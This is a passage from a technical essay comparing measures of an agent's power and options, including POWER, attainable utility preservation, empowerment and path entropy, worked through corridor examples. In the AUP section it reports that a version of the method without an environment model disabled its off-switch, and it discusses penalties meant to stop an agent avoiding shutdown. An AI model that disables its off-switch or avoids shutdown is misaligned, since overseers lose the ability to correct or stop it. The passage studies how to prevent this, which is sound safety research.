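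Moving to the state with more POWER is not necessarily optimal for most goals, either. In one of their examples, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, the agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3. Every non-dominated long-run outcome available from the second state is also available from the first. Yet moving to the first state is optimal with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the second, because the first state is a detour for most goals.

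### New states and the reward distribution

Keeping D the same is easy if the edit only adds a path to an existing state, like d in the corridor example. But if the edit creates new states, someone must assign rewards to them, which requires a new distribution. Turner and colleagues fix the set of states in advance, so this problem does not arise in their theorems.

The guarantee still holds if the new distribution leaves the joint distribution of rewards in the old states unchanged. Old options never visit the new states, so their values depend only on rewards in the old states. The expected maximum over the old options is therefore unchanged, and adding the new options cannot lower it.

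Independent rewards satisfy this condition, because the draw for an old state does not depend on how many other states exist. Independence is not necessary, though. For example, if a new state's reward always equaled r₁, the distribution over the old states would not change.

One natural distribution violates the condition. It gives reward 1 to one state chosen uniformly at random and reward 0 to all others. Each added state then makes every old state less likely to have the reward.

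Without d, the corridor example has ten states: s, h and the eight rooms. Instead of d, the edit adds a dead-end corridor of five cells, c₁ to c₅, entered from s. An agent that enters it has to keep moving until it reaches c₅, where it stays forever. With γ = 0.9, the best rescaled value for each possible reward position is as follows.

| Rewarded state | Best rescaled value |
|---|---|
| s | 0 |
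| h | 1 − γ = 0.1 |
| each of r₁, …, r₈ | γ = 0.9 |
| c₁ | 1 − γ = 0.1 |
| c₂ | (1 − γ)γ = 0.09 |
| c₃ | (1 − γ)γ² = 0.081 |
| c₄ | (1 − γ)γ³ = 0.0729 |
| c₅ | γ⁴ = 0.6561 |

Before the edit, the values for the ten states add up to 0 + 0.1 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.3, and POWER is 7.3/10 = 0.73. The five new values add up to 1, so after the edit POWER is 8.3/15, or about 0.553.

The agent can pursue each of the ten old goals as well as before, and it can now reach the reward for the five new ones. POWER falls because the probability of each old goal drops from 1/10 to 1/15, and the new goals are harder to achieve on average. If the five cells had existed from the start with no way in, the goal would have been drawn from fifteen states both before and after they became reachable. POWER would then have risen from 7.3/15, about 0.487, to 0.553.

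Whether POWER falls depends on the length of the blind corridor. The new values always add up to 1, because they are the rescaled weights of a single path, so with n cells POWER is 8.3/(10 + n). It rises to about 0.755 with one cell but falls to 0.692 with two. The fall also depends on the agent having to keep moving. If it could stop in any of the five cells, their values would be 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, and POWER would rise to about 0.760. Greater patience does not prevent the fall in the original example. In the limit as γ approaches 1, adding the corridor lowers POWER from 0.8 to 0.6.

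Other reward distributions cause the same problem. For example, a distribution might divide a fixed total reward among all the states, or rescale the rewards so that the best state in the environment always gets 1. In both cases, adding a state can change the rewards of the existing ones.

### Attainable utility preservation

A method can use optimal values without treating an increase in them as an improvement. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) to limit the side effects of an agent whose designers may have given it the wrong reward function. For example, a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers intended. AUP therefore discourages actions that greatly change how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

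The designer chooses auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest value the agent can achieve for Rᵢ if its first action is a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for a is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes the reward for its task minus a multiple of this penalty, scaled to the size of the Q-values.

Each Qᵢ is a maximum-based score, but the penalty depends on the absolute change, so a gain in options can increase it. In the corridor example, suppose a locked door separates s from d. One step before reaching s, the agent can either unlock the door remotely or do nothing, and both actions take it to s. With γ = 0.9 and an auxiliary goal that gives reward 1 only in d, the optimal value at s is 9 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked. One step earlier, the difference is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so this goal adds 8.1 to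 the penalty for unlocking the door, whereas a penalty on decreases alone would be 0.

The penalty covers increases so that designers can still correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, avoiding shutdown raises the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals compared with doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

Because Q-values assume optimal later actions, even the full penalty can be too small. Suppose the agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives reward 1 for every step it stays on. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. The two Q-values therefore differ by only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's default γ of 0.996. The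 remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction with a model of the environment before comparing the values. In the experiments, a version of AUP without such a model disabled the off-switch.

AUP needs few auxiliary goals. Five random reward functions were enough to avoid the side effect in a small grid world where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary reward function, learned from random exploration, in a much larger game with billions of states. On one task, their default version achieved 98 per cent of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty, with just over half the side effects. They suspect that optimal values are strongly correlated across goals, so that an action that harms one goal usually harms many. When they gave the penalty a large enough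 weight, the agent stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also defends using absolute change, arguing that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. But it notes that the original method requires the optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal and gives no principled way to choose the penalty weight and no formal guarantee on how often the agent will violate a safety target.

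## Empowerment as channel capacity

POWER needs a distribution over reward functions, and someone has to choose it. Empowerment uses no rewards at all. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and it receives a message by observing the state n steps later. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information it could get through:

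Eₙ(s) = max over p of I(A; Sₙ).

Here A is the action sequence, Sₙ is the state after n steps, and p is a probability distribution over action sequences. Information theorists call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel. The distribution that achieves it is used only to measure what the agent could do. As Salge and colleagues point out, an agent seeking empowerment does not normally choose its actions from that distribution.

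If actions are deterministic, knowing the action sequence removes all uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. This entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. On an infinite grid where the agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. For five steps, this is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

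In the corridor example, the agent can reach any of eight rooms in two steps from s, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With the exit to d, it can reach nine places, and this rises to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Its one-step empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

### Why a new action cannot lower capacity

Let Pₐ be the distribution of final states that action sequence a produces. Suppose the agent gains new sequences and every old Pₐ stays the same. Let C be the old capacity and p\* a distribution over the old sequences that achieves it. The agent can still use p\* by giving every new sequence probability zero. The final state then has the same distribution as before and depends on the actions in the same way, so the mutual information is still C and the new maximum is at least C.

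The lemma about maxima applies here too, with distributions over actions in place of single options. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a box on a grid. When the box is fixed, the agent has to walk around it, and its five-step empowerment is between 5.86 and 5.93 bits, depending on where it stands. If the agent can push the box, it can still walk around it, but it can also leave the box in new places, and the range rises to between 5.93 and 7.79 bits. The agent must sense the box to gain this empowerment; if it senses only its own position, it has 5.93 bits everywhere.

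The proof assumes that each old action sequence keeps its outcome distribution. When transitions are random, this is a stronger condition than F(s) ⊆ F′(s). Suppose the first step puts the agent in one of two lifts at random, and at the second step it presses one of two buttons to go to the top floor or the ground floor. If the buttons work the same way in both lifts, the agent's two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Swapping the wires in one lift leaves F(s) unchanged, because a policy can still take the agent to either floor with certainty by pressing different buttons in the two lifts. But an agent that must fix both actions in advance now reaches each floor with probability 1/2 whatever it chooses, so its empowerment is 0.

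This can be fixed by letting the agent react to what it observes, so that the inputs to the channel are policies instead of fixed sequences. F(s) ⊆ F′(s) then suffices for the proof, because each option determines the probability of every state at every step. Salge and colleagues report that most work on empowerment uses fixed sequences because they are easier to compute with, and they expect the difference to be small in most scenarios. In the lifts example, however, the difference equals the full score. There is no difference in a deterministic environment such as the corridor.

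### When capacity rises

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is 0 when the two are identical and infinite when P can produce an outcome that Q cannot. Mutual information is an average of such divergences,

I(A; Sₙ) = Σ p(a) D(Pₐ‖q), with q = Σ p(a)Pₐ,

and Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, define empowerment in this form. An agent has a lot of control if its individual actions lead to outcomes far from the average outcome.

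Let q\* be the average outcome distribution under the old optimum. Adding an action b raises the capacity if and only if

D(P_b‖q\*) > C.

The proof uses an identity that holds for every distribution p over the actions, where q is the average outcome under p:

Σ p(a) D(Pₐ‖q\*) = I + D(q‖q\*).

Every old action has a divergence from q\* of at most C, because otherwise shifting a little probability to that action would have raised the mutual information above its maximum. If the new action's divergence is also at most C, the left-hand side is at most C for every p, and so is I. The capacity therefore stays the same.

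If D(P_b‖q\*) is greater than C but finite, give b a small probability ε and multiply the old probabilities by 1 − ε. By the identity, the mutual information becomes

C + ε(D(P_b‖q\*) − C) − D(q‖q\*).

The last term shrinks in proportion to ε², so for small enough ε the middle term outweighs it and the total exceeds C.

An infinite divergence means that b can lead to a state that no old action reaches. If b does so with probability m, that state contributes about εm log₂(1/ε) bits, which for small ε outweighs any loss proportional to ε. The capacity therefore rises however rarely the new state occurs. For example, an agent with two actions that lead to two different states has a capacity of 1 bit. If it gains a third action that leads to the first state 99 times in 100 and to a new state once in 100, its capacity rises to about 1.003 bits. If the third action instead leads to the first state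 nine times in ten and otherwise to the second, its divergence from q\* is about 0.53 bits, and the capacity stays at 1 bit.

An added action can be useful for some goal without raising empowerment. Take an agent with two actions and three final states:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first old action | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| second old action | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| new action | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

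The old capacity is about 0.447 bits, with q\* = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The new action's divergence from q\* is only about 0.064 bits, so empowerment does not change. But the new action doubles an agent's chance of reaching state 3 if it wants to be there, so POWER rises under any sufficiently wide distribution of rewards. Empowerment would start to rise only if the new action reached state 3 about 40 per cent of the time, with the rest split equally between the other two states.

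### Empowerment as a radius

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the strictness condition a geometric form. In their version the agent follows a policy and stops at a random moment, with probability 1 − γ at each step. The state where it stops has the distribution (1 − γ)f, which is an option's visit distribution scaled to add up to 1. Let P(s) be the set of all such distributions the agent can bring about from s, including those it gets by randomizing. Their theorem, which extends earlier work by Eysenbach and others, says that

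E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q).

Empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that covers the set of reachable distributions. The ball's centre is the distribution q that minimises the largest divergence D(p‖q) over all reachable distributions p, and the radius is that minimised value. Divergence is not a true distance, since D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) can differ. The centre is unique, and every behaviour used in an optimal mix produces a distribution on the ball's surface.

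The inclusion requirement follows because adding options to P(s) cannot reduce the distance from any given centre to the farthest point, so it cannot reduce the smallest possible radius. The radius stays the same if a new option lies inside the old ball, but must increase if the option lies outside, because no other ball of the same size covered the old set.

Take the corridor with γ = 0.9. Before the edit, each option puts 0.1 on s, 0.09 on the hub and 0.81 on its room. The centre spreads the 0.81 equally over the eight rooms, and every option lies 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 bits from it. Afterwards the capacity is

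γ log₂(1 + 2^(3γ)),

or about 2.62 bits. The optimal mix gives the option ending in d a probability of about 0.133 and each room about 0.108. The agent that heads for d wastes no time in the hub, where an observer could not tell which room it was heading for, so its destination is easier to infer.

The theorem also implies that any added option that raises this kind of empowerment raises POWER too, if the reward distribution is wide enough. Divergence from a fixed centre is convex, so a ball that covers the old options also covers every weighted average of them. An added option that raises empowerment lies outside the ball, so it is not such an average and is strictly best for some reward function. The table of three final states shows that an option can also raise POWER without raising this kind of empowerment.

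### Uniform choice instead of the best choice

Mutual information is easier to compute without the maximization, by assuming that all actions are equally likely, but this makes it an averaging score. Two actions with different outcomes give 1 bit. If 98 duplicates of one action are added, the agent produces the other action's outcome once in 100 tries on average. The mutual information under uniform choice falls to about 0.08 bits, the entropy of the outcome, although the agent can still bring about either result at will. Capacity stays at 1 bit because the maximizing distribution can give the duplicates zero probability.

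Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use almost the same numbers to argue for capacity. Their agent has 100 actions with identical effects and then enters a state where one of them leads somewhere else. They put the uniform score there at about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the capacity at 0.69. The uniform score is therefore close to zero even though the agent now has a real choice.

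The exact condition for a fall comes from splitting the information in two. Suppose the new actions together have probability w and all produce the same outcome distribution, while the old ones keep their relative probabilities. Let I be the old mutual information, and let J be the information that the final state gives about whether the agent took a new action or an old one. The new score is

(1 − w)I + J,

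which is lower than I exactly when J < wI.

The score can fall even when the new action doesn't duplicate an existing one. Suppose an agent with two distinguishable actions gains a third that tosses a coin between the same two outcomes. The final state carries no information about whether the agent took the new action, so J = 0 and the score falls from 1 bit to 2/3 of a bit.

A dead end with a new final state can have the same effect. In the corridor, suppose every state has eight actions and all eight actions at s lead to the hub. The uniform two-step score is then 3 bits. Redirecting k of the eight actions at s to d gives w = k/8.

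| Actions at s redirected to d | Uniform score | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 3.17 |

With three or more redirected actions, the agent gains a destination and loses nothing, but its uniform score drops below the original 3 bits. Counting each of the nine options once, with equal weight, would instead give a score of log₂ 9, which is above the original.

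Longer horizons can produce a similar drop. Jung and colleagues calculate both scores for a small environment with two actions and three states, one of which is inescapable. From one state the two actions have distinct outcomes, and the capacity stays at the equivalent of two distinguishable outcomes for every horizon from one step to five. Under uniform choice the equivalent number falls from 2 to 1.14, because most of the 32 five-step sequences end in the inescapable state. The example does not directly test the inclusion requirement, because it changes the horizon instead of adding an option at a fixed horizon. But the score drops for the same reason, which is that sequences with the same outcome take up most of the weight.

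Someone might divide capacity by its upper limit, the logarithm of the number of actions, to find what share of the action set the agent uses. This ratio can fall when actions are added, even though capacity is a maximum. Two distinguishable actions score 1/log₂ 2 = 1. Adding the 98 duplicates leaves capacity at 1 bit but lowers the ratio to 1/log₂ 100, or about 0.15. The ratio falls whenever capacity grows by a smaller proportion than the logarithm of the number of actions.

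### Potential and effective empowerment

Ji and colleagues call the channel's capacity *potential empowerment*. They contrast it with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information that a particular set of learned behaviours, or *skills*, achieves when the agent chooses uniformly among them. Capdepuy had earlier drawn the same distinction under slightly different names. In Ji and colleagues' example, a hiker on a summit has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down. Effective empowerment measures how distinct the hiker's learned descents are.

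Potential empowerment depends only on the option set, while effective empowerment also depends on what the agent has learned. If an agent relearns its skills from scratch after gaining an option, it may end up with a worse set of skills than before, and the inclusion proof does not rule this out.

Uniform choice is harmless if the skills form a continuum and the agent optimizes how it uses them, because it can assign a larger portion of the continuum to a behaviour that should be more likely. With a finite list of skills, it cannot always do this. Ji and colleagues prove this with an agent that has two possible final states and can reach the first with any probability up to 1/2. Its best two skills are one that never reaches the first state and one that reaches it half the time. The optimal mix uses the second skill with probability 2/5 and achieves about 0.322 bits, compared with 0.311 under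 equal probabilities.

A measure with a fixed number of skills can still meet the inclusion requirement. If the agent optimizes all the skills, added options cannot lower its best score, because it can keep the old assignment of behaviours to skills. But the score may be unable to rise. With eight equally likely skills, two-step empowerment in the corridor is 3 bits both before and after the edit, the most that eight skills can carry. The score can fall if the designer adds one skill per option and keeps the skills equally likely, as with the coin-tossing action.

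### Estimates from samples

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so researchers often estimate capacity from a sample. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, do this for deterministic environments. They draw m random action sequences, count the different states these reach, and take the logarithm. If a random sequence ends in state x with probability p(x), they approximate the estimate by

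log Σₓ (1 − (1 − p(x))ᵐ).

It approaches the true value from below as m grows. In their simulations with ten reachable states, well under 50 samples gave a good estimate when all ten were equally likely, but uneven distributions needed more samples.

A dead end makes the distribution uneven. In the corridor with eight actions per state, 20 samples give an estimate of about 2.90 bits before the edit. If half the actions at s then lead to d, about half the samples end there and fewer reach the rooms. The estimate falls to about 2.77 bits, while true empowerment rises from 3 to 3.17 bits.

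In their grid experiments, Ji and colleagues instead draw several hundred random reward functions for each starting state, find the best option for each function, and compute the capacity over those options. This estimate is also a lower bound, and it can also fall. Suppose a very small sample has two reward functions, whose best options before the edit end in r₁ and r₂. If both functions give more reward to d than to any room, the new option is best for both after the edit. The sample then contains only one option, so the estimate is 0. Larger samples make this unlikely, and keeping the options found before the edit and adding the new ones to them prevents it altogether.

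Optimizing over a restricted family of distributions causes a different problem. Karl and colleagues handle continuous actions by considering only normal distributions over them. The inclusion proof requires a distribution that can ignore a new action, but a normal distribution gives some weight to every region of the action space, so it cannot ignore a new action placed among useful old ones.

The standard *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which computes capacity for a finite set of actions, has no such restriction. It repeatedly multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of D(Pₐ‖q) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability toward actions with distinctive outcomes. But multiplication can't raise a probability of zero, so if the algorithm restarts from the old optimum with the new action at zero, it will return the old capacity even if the true capacity has risen.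 Giving the new action a small positive probability before restarting avoids this problem.

### Control over the route

Empowerment satisfies the inclusion requirement, but it is not sensitive to every kind of control. Turner and colleagues claim that POWER matches intuition in some situations where empowerment does not. The two measures can differ, for example, in their sensitivity to control over the route.

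In a modified corridor, s leads to two hubs, h and k. In the first version, h opens onto r₁ to r₄ and k onto r₅ to r₈. In the second, added doors let each hub open onto all eight rooms, which raises the agent's options at s from eight to sixteen. In both versions, its empowerment is 1 bit for a one-step horizon and 3 bits for every longer horizon. But the agent can choose its hub and room independently only in the second version, so if there is a reward in k and another in r₁, it can collect both only there. POWER is higher in the second version for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

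The version with a random stopping time does not detect it either. With γ = 0.9, the hub contributes 0.09 × 1 bit and the room 0.81 × 3 bits, for a total of 2.52 bits in both versions. The eight new options lie exactly on the surface of the old ball, because an observer who sees the agent at a single moment learns about its hub or its room but never about the combination.

Making the whole trajectory the channel's output solves this. The score then rises from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 16 = 4, and the inclusion proof works as before. Salge and colleagues mention a less studied variant, *interleaved empowerment*, that partly does this by including observations the agent makes before its last action.

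### Empowerment and expected reward

For finite environments, Ji and colleagues prove that high empowerment guarantees some ability to pursue unknown goals. They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance equal to the number of states, and let the agent pick its best skill once it knows the rewards. The agent's expected reward is then at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between skill and final state.

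The guarantee does not extend to continuous environments where nearby states have similar rewards. Suppose K skills lead to K different points within a tiny region of radius ε. Empowerment is γ log₂ K and grows without limit as K increases. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. Like Pattanaik and Xu's count of alternatives, empowerment counts near-duplicates as fully separate options, provided the agent can tell them apart.

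Even in finite environments, the state with more empowerment may not be the better one for unknown goals. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that can reach either of two final states with certainty to one that can aim for any of three. The second agent reaches its target 23 times in 30 and otherwise lands in one of the other two states with equal probability. The first agent has more empowerment, but the second has the higher expected reward under their assumptions.

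The result depends on how the rewards are scaled. The variance of each state's reward is set to the number of targets, so rewards vary more for the agent with three targets. With independent uniform rewards, as in the earlier POWER calculations, the agent with two reliable targets is slightly ahead. Empowerment and POWER disagree again if the agent with three targets hits its intended target more than 7 times in 9.

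| Targets | Chance of hitting the intended one | Empowerment in bits | Expected reward, Ji and colleagues' scaling | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 1 | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.667 |
| three | 23/30 | 0.568 | 0.953 | 0.663 |
| three | 0.8 | 0.663 | 1.026 | 0.675 |

Neither agent's option set contains the other's, because the first cannot aim at the third state and the second cannot reach any state with certainty. The inclusion requirement does not determine which should score higher, so two scores can both satisfy it while ranking the agents differently. The requirement does apply when either agent is compared with one that has both sets of options. With the 23-in-30 version and two of the three targets reachable with certainty, that agent has about 1.26 bits, more than either of the others.

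## Random walks and path entropy

A simple way to score a state is to let the agent move at random from it and average the results. This needs no optimization, and anyone with a simulator can estimate the score. But the agent's measured ability then depends on how often it enters each branch by chance, so adding a branch can lower the score.

### The value of moving at random

Suppose an agent in state s picks each of its n actions with equal probability and also moves at random in every later state. Let V be the average value of the n actions for some reward function, and suppose the agent gains an action worth v. If it never comes back to s, the old actions keep their values and the score becomes

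(nV + v)/(n + 1).

As with any arithmetic mean, the new entry lowers it exactly when v < V.

If the agent can return to s, the new action also changes the values of the old ones, because they may lead back to s, where the agent may now take the new action. A quantitative version of the *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, covers this case. Let V be the value of s under the old random walk, and let v be the value of taking the new action once and following the old walk from then on. The new score V′ satisfies

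V′ − V = N(v − V)/(n + 1),

where N is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new walk, counting the visit at step 0. Since N is at least 1, return paths affect the size of the change but not its direction.

For example, suppose s gives a reward of 1 at every step and the agent can only stay there. With γ = 0.9, the value of s is 10. If we add a detour to a state that gives 0 and sends the agent straight back, taking it once lowers the value only slightly, to v = 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. But a random walker takes the detour on half of its visits to s, so its score N falls from 10 to about 6.9, while the optimal value stays at 10.

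In the corridor example, we compute the random walker's score at s by subtracting the reward at s and rescaling, as for POWER. If the hub and the eight rooms each have reward 1/2 and the dead end d has reward 0, the score is 1/2 before d is added. Afterward, the walker goes to d half the time, so the score falls to 1/4. Giving each of the nine options equal weight would lower the score only to 4/9. The random walk lowers it more because d is one of two exits from s, while the eight rooms share the other.

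Averaging over goals does not fix this. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution with mean 1/2, the random walker's expected score is

Σ f(x) · 1/2 = 1/2,

where f(x) is the rescaled discounted time in state x, which adds up to 1. The result is 1/2 before and after the edit, and 1/2 in every other state of every other environment. The score no longer falls, but it also registers no options at all. An agent that can only stand still scores as much as one that can go anywhere. POWER does rise in the same example, because the agent learns its goal before it moves. A random walker would ignore the goal even if it knew it.

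### When path entropy falls

Path entropy needs no rewards. It is the Shannon entropy of the path the agent takes from s up to some horizon, so its value depends on the rule that generates the paths. Suppose first that the agent follows fixed probabilities, and let H_old be the path entropy before the edit. The agent then gains an action that it takes with probability ε, and the old actions keep their relative probabilities. Let H_new be the entropy of the rest of the path after the new action. If the agent does not return to s within the horizon and every new path differs from every old one, the entropy becomes

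h(ε) + (1 − ε)H_old + εH_new,

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

To see why, imagine learning about the path in two stages. Finding out whether the agent took the new action provides h(ε) bits. What remains uncertain is H_old bits if it did not take the action and H_new bits if it did. Subtracting H_old gives the change, h(ε) − ε(H_old − H_new). Path entropy therefore falls exactly when

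H_old − H_new > h(ε)/ε.

An extra action makes the next step less predictable, which raises the entropy. It also diverts the agent from its old futures a fraction ε of the time, which lowers the entropy if those futures were more varied than the new one. In the corridor, the path entropy is 3 bits before the edit, one for each doubling from one room to eight. Afterward, ε = 1/2 and H_new = 0, so it falls to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 bits.

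For an agent that chooses uniformly among its actions, ε is 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is (n + 1) log₂(n + 1) − n log₂ n. The table also gives each threshold as a number of equally likely old paths. Adding a dead end lowers the score if the agent had more such paths than that number.

| Old actions at s | Probability of the new action | Threshold for H_old − H_new, in bits | Equally likely old paths |
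|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 4.69 | 25.8 |

If there were four rooms behind the hub instead of eight, adding the dead end would leave the score at 2 bits. With two rooms, it would raise the score from 1 bit to 1.5. The dead end therefore raises the score when there are fewer than four rooms and lowers it when there are more.

A longer horizon has a similar effect. In a tree where every node has two branches, adding a dead end as a third branch at the root raises the entropy over one step from 1 bit to 1.58, and over two steps from 2 to 2.25. But it lowers the entropy over three steps from 3 to 2.92, and over ten steps from 10 to 7.58. Each further step adds one bit to the entropy of the original branches and none to the dead end, so in this tree any fixed ε lowers the score once the horizon is long enough.

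The condition also shows how much the result depends on action labels. If s has eight duplicate actions leading to the hub and the edit redirects some of them to d, path entropy equals mutual information under uniform action choice, because in the corridor the final state determines the whole path. Path entropy rises to 3.17 bits with one redirected action and drops to 2.5 bits with four. According to the condition, the edit switches from raising path entropy to lowering it at an ε of about 0.29.

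This dependence disappears if the path includes the actions and every state has the same number of them. With eight actions per state, each step adds 3 bits wherever the agent is, so the two-step score is 6 bits before and after any edit. The score never falls, but only because it is constant, like the random-policy value with identically distributed rewards.

### Causal path entropy

The best-known use of path entropy comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that adaptive behaviour might arise from a force that pushes a system toward states with more varied futures. Their *causal path entropy* is

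S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

Here x(0) is the present state, which identifies X, and the integral runs over all paths x(t) of duration τ that start there. Boltzmann's constant k_B sets the units. The force is T_c ∇S_c, which points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest. The "causal path temperature" T_c scales the force.

In simulations, the force pushed a particle toward the centre of its box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which released a third disc stuck inside. In another simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled opposite ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach.

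Causal path entropy weights each path by its probability, although Wissner-Gross and Freer describe agents under the causal entropic force as maximizing the "diversity of accessible future paths". *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) likewise calls the entropy a measure of the diversity of options available to an agent. In the simulated systems, a path's probability comes from the internal forces and from random kicks that a heat reservoir delivers at short, regular intervals. No one chooses where to go, so a path that the system could follow under deliberate control contributes almost nothing if random kicks would hardly ever produce it. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic. Without noise, the corridor has a causal path entropy of 0 however many rooms it has.

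Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should also vanish in the simulated examples. He considers a system that moves in discrete time steps, where the next state depends only on the present one. Its path entropy is then a sum over steps:

S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σ E[s_t(x_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T − 1,

where s_t(x) is the entropy of the next step from state x. If each step adds Gaussian noise, s_t(x) depends only on the covariance of that noise. When the noise is the same in every state, every starting point has the same path entropy, and an entropy that is the same everywhere exerts no force. Making the time steps shorter does not help. In the limit of continuous time the entropy diverges, and replacing it with a relative entropy requires reference dynamics that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

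Kappen considers two possible exceptions to his argument. Walls that absorb the particle would make the entropy depend on the starting point, but he notes that the reported simulations use elastic collisions, and he treats paths with such collisions as mirror images of paths without them. His formula also may not hold if part of the system is unobserved. He suggests this might explain the results for the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not for the particle in the box or the pole. His argument is an identity about the stated formula, so anyone defending the explanation must show which of its assumptions the simulations break.

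Despite the objection, path entropy varies in the corridor, where the hub has eight exits and a room has none. The objection is closely related to the case of eight recorded actions per state, since in both cases every step adds the same entropy wherever the agent is. A dead end lowers path entropy so much because every step the agent spends there contributes zero to Kappen's sum.

The sum has a further use. It turns path entropy into the value of a random walk whose reward in each state is the entropy of the next step. With discounting, the formula for return paths then applies here too. If the new action leads with certainty to a state x, discounted path entropy falls exactly when

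H(s) − γH(x) > h(ε)/ε,

with both entropies computed for the old walk. As before, repeated visits to s magnify the change without reversing it.

### Counting paths instead of weighting them

Lade, Walker and Haider (2019), in *Resilience as pathway diversity*, use causal path entropy to measure how resilient people and communities are, without claiming that anything in nature maximizes it. They replace the integral with a sum and apply it to a small model of a poverty trap. A household moves between a state of relative freedom, a worse state from which it usually recovers, and a trap from which it rarely does. Over ten transitions, the trap has the lowest entropy and the state of freedom has the highest. But the trap would score as highly resilient on a measure of persistence, because households stay in it.

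In a second model, Lade and colleagues count pathways. A farmer who grows mixed crops can continue, switch to several varieties of one crop, move into tourism or exit. Some of these moves are irreversible, and exit is final. Over two years the farmer has ten pathways, all counted equally, including exit in the first year.

We can test the two measures by comparing a farmer who can exit from the second year onward with one who can also exit in the first. The table gives entropies for a farmer who picks at random among the available choices each year. The three-year figures assume that the same choices stay open.

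| Horizon | Pathways without early exit | Pathways with early exit | Entropy without early exit | Entropy with early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two years | 9 | 10 | 3.11 bits | 3.15 bits |
| three years | 19 | 20 | 3.95 bits | 3.77 bits |

The count rises by one at either horizon. The entropy crosses the threshold for three old actions, about 3.25 bits, between the second and third years. A planner who used entropy would conclude that permission to leave early makes the farmer slightly more resilient over two years but less resilient over three.

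Counting paths is equivalent to measuring their entropy when all are equally likely, since N equally likely paths have an entropy of log₂ N. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, attribute this equal weighting to Wissner-Gross and Freer, although Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula takes its probabilities from the dynamics. In Mann and Garnett's main example, an agent faces two doors, one leading to four further options and the other to one. If all five paths are equally likely, the agent takes the first door with probability 4/5, and the path entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the agent picked a door at random, the entropy would be only 2 bits, the same as if the second door did not exist.

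Mann and Garnett apply the rule to groups whose members do not know which door is which. They average over the two possibilities and predict that the members tend to choose the same door.

In the corridor, weighting all paths equally sends the agent to the hub with probability 8/9 and to d with probability 1/9. Adding d raises the score from log₂ 8 (3 bits) to log₂ 9 (about 3.17 bits), while the random walker's entropy falls to 2.5 bits. In the tree with two branches at every node, adding a dead end at the root raises the ten-step score from 10 bits to about 10.001.

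Mann and Garnett also allow for branches that end before the horizon. Their rule spreads the agents over the end points at the final level, so these branches get no weight. Adding one leaves the score unchanged, which still satisfies the inclusion requirement.

### Maximizing over policies

Equal weighting works because it gives the new action the best possible probability. In the formula for path entropy, treat ε as adjustable. The entropy is highest when

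ε = 2^(H_new) / (2^(H_old) + 2^(H_new)),

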